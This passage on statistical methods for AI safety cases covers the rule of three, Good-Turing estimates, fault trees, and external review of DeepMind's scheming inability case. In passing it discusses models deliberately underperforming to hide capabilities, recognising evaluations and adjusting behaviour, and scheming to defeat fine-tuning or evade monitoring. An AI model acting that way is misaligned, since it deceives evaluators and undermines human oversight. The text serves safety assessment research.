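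People usually notice what the items have in common only after a surprise, as Schneider said of QCA researchers. That need not be a problem if they write the definition down before the next test. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form that would make this easy to check. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case, and each card has fields for its date, version and status, the event that triggered it, and any remaining risk. A reviewer could then compare a definition's date with the date of the test it is supposed to have passed.

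A definition written early enough may still be too broad, so evaluators also need to recalculate RoN, the score that falls to zero when nearly every case meets the requirement. They can do some of this work without data. Dul notes that researchers could easily have recognised some trivial necessary conditions before doing any analysis.

### Evidence from after the revision

When a success leads us to add an item to the list, it is good evidence that the item belongs there, but it cannot also confirm that the longer list is complete.

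Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula that makes this precise. They take it from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Let C be the claim, E₁ the evidence already counted and E₂ some further evidence:

P(C | E₂ ∧ E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which E₂ raises confidence in C. If E₂ is a success that E₁ already includes, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the factor is 1 and confidence in C does not change.

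New evidence supports a claim most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose evaluators are 60% confident in their list. A result they would expect 95% of the time if the list is right, but only 70% of the time overall, raises their confidence to 81%. If they would expect the result 93% of the time overall, their confidence rises only to 61%. An outside team's failure to find an unlisted route after trying hard may therefore raise confidence more than another batch of runs with the same model, whose results evaluators would usually have expected anyway.

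#### The rule of three

Suppose the evaluators fix their two-item list, then run new tests and record 40 successes, all involving at least one item on the list. If p is the true share of successes that involve neither item, the chance of seeing no such exceptions in 40 successes is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 7.2%, so a higher exception rate would be hard to reconcile with the results.

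The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound as 3/n after n successes with no exception. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 40 successes, it gives 3/40, or 7.5%. To bring the bound down to 1%, the evaluators would need about 300 new successes without an exception.

This limit applies to the share of successes that are exceptions, not to how often systems that lack every item succeed. Estimating that rate requires knowing how many such systems the evaluators tried, as in the invented example of 200 runs. If every run had at least one of the items, no exception was possible, so the perfect record is no evidence that a system needs one of them to succeed.

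#### The Good-Turing estimate

The rule of three gives an upper limit. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a best estimate of the chance that the next success will use a route nobody has seen:

chance of an unseen route ≈ (routes seen exactly once) / (number of successes)

In the example that prompted the revision, 39 successes used exploits and one used a misconfiguration. Misconfiguration was the only route that appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 1/40, or 2.5%.

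The reasoning behind the estimate is to suppose that each of the 40 successes in turn had happened last. Only the misconfiguration would have been new to the evaluators, because they would already have seen other exploits if an exploit had come last. The estimate assumes that new kinds of success will continue to appear at that rate of one in 40. The misconfiguration is therefore a legitimate reason to expect more successes of new kinds, though it cannot confirm that the list is complete.

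The estimate depends on what counts as a separate route. If the evaluators divided exploits by the type of flaw, and five types appeared only once, there would be six routes seen once and the estimate would be 15%. The evaluators need to settle their categories before they count. The estimate is also rough when so few routes appear once. If none did, it would be zero, but other routes could still exist.

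#### When the sampling assumptions fail

Both calculations assume that the successes are independent and that future successes will come from the same mix of models, targets, tools and budgets. They also assume that the evaluators can tell which route each success used.

Copies of one model don't fit the first assumption well. If the 40 successes came from four models, and each model always used the same route, the evaluators effectively have four observations. The upper bound on the rate of exceptions then rises from 7% to about 53%.

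A new model breaks the second assumption if it can use routes that were too hard for older ones. GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so a sample of Sol's successes elsewhere could not have included whatever Astra did there. An adversary breaks the assumption deliberately. Even if only 2.5% of ordinary successes use an unlisted route, an attacker who knows that the listed routes are closed may look only for unlisted ones, so 2.5% is not even a rough guide to what that attacker will do.

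To check a claim about what a catastrophe requires, evaluators can collect successes on safe tasks rather than wait for 40 catastrophes, but even these successes may be scarce. The trial with 153 novices produced nine on its core tasks. Even if all nine involved at least one listed item, the 95% upper bound on the share of successes that involve none would be 28%. It may be better to test systems that lack every listed item, give them strong incentives and plenty of help to succeed, and count their failures. About 300 independent failures with no success would put the 95% upper bound on their success rate at 1%. This result would apply only to the safe task, so evaluators would still have to argue that the harmful one is at least as hard.

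### Ruling out every item

Suppose the tests report that a system has none of the listed capabilities. If it can do the harm anyway, either a route exists that is not on the list, or the system has a listed capability that a test missed. The chance that at least one of several things is true is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With k items on the list:

P(the system can do the harm) ≤ P(an unlisted route exists) + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ

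Here m₁ is the chance that the system has the first capability despite the test result, and so on. The following numbers are invented, with each m set at 2%:

| Items on the list | Chance of an unlisted route | Chance of a missed capability, added up | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% | 8% |

The second item is worth adding because it reduces doubt about the list by seven percentage points and increases doubt about the tests by two. The third is not worth adding, since it reduces doubt about the list by only one point and also increases doubt about the tests by two.

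Thinking of a third route does not make the system more dangerous. The 7% bound still applies, and the developer can keep using it. The bound rises to 8% because adding up the chances counts some possibilities twice. For example, an unlisted route that nobody can use does no harm, but the sum still includes it.

A developer can leave out the third item only while it is a guess. Once a system has caused the harm by that route without either of the other two capabilities, an unlisted route certainly exists, so the first term of the sum for the two-item list becomes 100%. The developer then has to add the third item, regardless of how that changes the sum.

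#### What a miss rate means

The 2% is the chance that a capability is present after a test has failed to find it, not the share of capable systems that the test misses. Suppose a test misses 2% of capable systems and never raises a false alarm. If evaluators thought beforehand that the system had a 50% chance of having the capability, a clean result lowers that to about 2%. If they thought the chance was 90%, it falls only to about 15%. A developer testing a new model that is probably stronger than the last one is closer to the 90% case.

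Tests often fail for the same reason. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms might hide all three capabilities at once. The chance of at least one miss could then be close to 2%, rather than the 6% given by adding the three chances together. But a common cause of failure also affects how high each miss rate should be. If there is a 10% chance that a capable model is underperforming throughout, then 2% was too low for every test.

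*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines an inability argument and lists as one open doubt that a model might recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. It rates this doubt as high for the inability part of the case and not applicable to the parts that depend on control.

#### How much the numbers can bear

Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the same kind of sum to a small part of the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues. This part has seven components, all of which have to hold, so a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in its conclusion. If the components are independent, multiplying the probabilities instead of adding up the doubts gives almost the same answer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach, and the whole safety case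 is much larger.

They also looked for a repeatable way to estimate the probabilities. They had 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play experts with different backgrounds and revise their answers over several rounds. For seven of the eight doubts about the cyber case, the average estimated probability that the doubt was justified was between 62% and 73%. It was 19% for the eighth, that models might scheme and so defeat fine-tuning. The results varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but 50 copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

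Many practitioners distrust such figures. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Even the developers of Assurance 2.0 say that the absolute values mean little and recommend using them for comparisons. Used this way, the table of invented numbers can help a developer decide whether to spend effort on a third item or on better tests for the first two, but the 7% is not a measured risk.

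#### When the harm requires two capabilities together

The calculation changes if the harm requires several capabilities at once. For example, in a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model could do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both stealth as good as the best humans' and a basic awareness of its own situation. By that argument, a model that lacks either one is safe.

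For a harm that requires both capabilities, both tests must miss a capability before the argument fails. If each test has a 2% chance of missing, the chance that both miss is at most 2%, and only 0.04% if the misses are independent. But DeepMind's claim that both are necessary would be false if some route to the harm needed just one of them, whereas a disjunctive claim could still be true. Changing "both" to "either" therefore makes the necessity premise more likely to be true but the absence premise harder to prove.

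Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found both premises weak. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant capabilities in actual use. The stealth tests were also less independent of one another than one would expect from their number, so the 0.04% figure would not fairly describe this case.

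### Arguing that the list is complete

The probability of an unlisted route is the hardest number in the sum to justify. Safety engineers have had the same problem for decades with fault trees, the diagrams that the UK AI Security Institute adapted for RepliBench. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began teaching its staff and contractors to use them in 1975, and later published a handbook after a review group recommended wider use of fault trees and event trees.

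When an analyst joins causes with an "or" in a fault tree, they assume that these are the only ways that part of the failure can happen. This assumption is only as reliable as the analyst's knowledge of the possible causes. An event tree, which works forwards from a starting event to its possible results, allows a partial check, because the probabilities of all the results must add up to 1. The probabilities of the causes in a fault tree don't have to add up to a fixed total, so their sum can't reveal that a cause is missing.

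A missing cause can dominate the risk in a system that is otherwise very safe. Suppose the known causes of a failure add up to 1 chance in 10,000, and an unknown cause adds 1 in 1,000. The true risk is then about 11 times the figure from the tree, and making the known parts more reliable would hardly reduce it.

Analysts can make any fault tree logically complete by adding "some other cause", but nobody can test for that item, just as nobody can test for "something else" in Sotala's list of capabilities. The item is still useful if the analyst gives it a probability and defends the figure. Evidence for the figure can come from the record of similar systems, the maturity of the technology and the thoroughness of the search for causes. AI developers have a shorter record to draw on than pump designers do, and it comes mostly from models weaker than the one in question.

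#### Searching for missing routes

Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend giving the search to people who want the safety case to fail. A developer's own team has reasons to find the system safe, and they compare that team to a defence lawyer, whose arguments a prosecutor must answer. One item on their checklist is whether the team has included at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing. They also mention an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

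The review of DeepMind's safety case shows what such a search can achieve. Six people spent about four person-months on the review, with little help from the company, and found two cases of severe harm that had happened without exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code, sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

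Neither incident is strictly a deviant success, because both were accidents and no AI was pursuing its own aims. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence against DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind used to support its necessity premise. Someone who wanted to cause such an outage would have to disguise a bad update as a good one, but this might take far less stealth than the best humans are capable of. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the stealth requirement is not established.

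*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts safety cases, in which analysts start from a claim and look for support, with risk modelling, in which they trace chains of events towards harm. Starting from the claim can miss parts of the risk, so the paper recommends using the results of risk modelling as inputs to the safety case. For a disjunctive requirement, this means listing the routes before deciding which capabilities to call necessary.

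Two teams that search separately can also estimate how many routes both have missed. Suppose one team lists ten routes, another lists eight, and six routes are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60% of the routes that exist. If so, its eight routes are 60% of a total of about 13. The teams have 12 different routes between them, so roughly one is missing.

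Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that every route is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to be true here. People with similar training will think of the same obvious routes and overlook the same unusual ones, which makes the estimate too low. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises the possibility that an AI might use strategies that have no human counterpart, and adding more human teams would not rule this out. The paper lists this problem as unresolved for inability arguments and says there is no available alternative to comparing the system with humans.

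#### Lists that follow from the harm itself

Developers can sometimes identify something that every method requires, even though nobody can prove that a list of methods is complete. A running copy of a model, by its nature, needs a computer, however the model obtained it. "Resources" is therefore a much safer requirement for self-replication than "money or rented compute". An argument based on a requirement shared by every method can cover strategies that no human has imagined.

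However, requirements of this sort are often easy to meet. Nearly every deployed model already has a computer to run on, so requiring one rules out very little. If a developer makes the requirement more demanding, for example by specifying enough hardware to support a growing population of copies, the argument again depends on circumstances, such as how many servers are poorly defended.

Monitoring after release is the usual answer to routes that nobody foresaw. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that monitoring may also miss something, and that the developer is supposed to assess the resulting risk but has little basis for doing so if the attack is of an unknown kind. They suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that society can absorb a harm that both testing and monitoring missed.

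The safety case examined in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* combines DeepMind's inability argument with control mechanisms and other safeguards. Doubts that would defeat a standalone inability argument therefore weaken the overall safety case less. The paper nevertheless finds strong reasons to remove the inability argument altogether.
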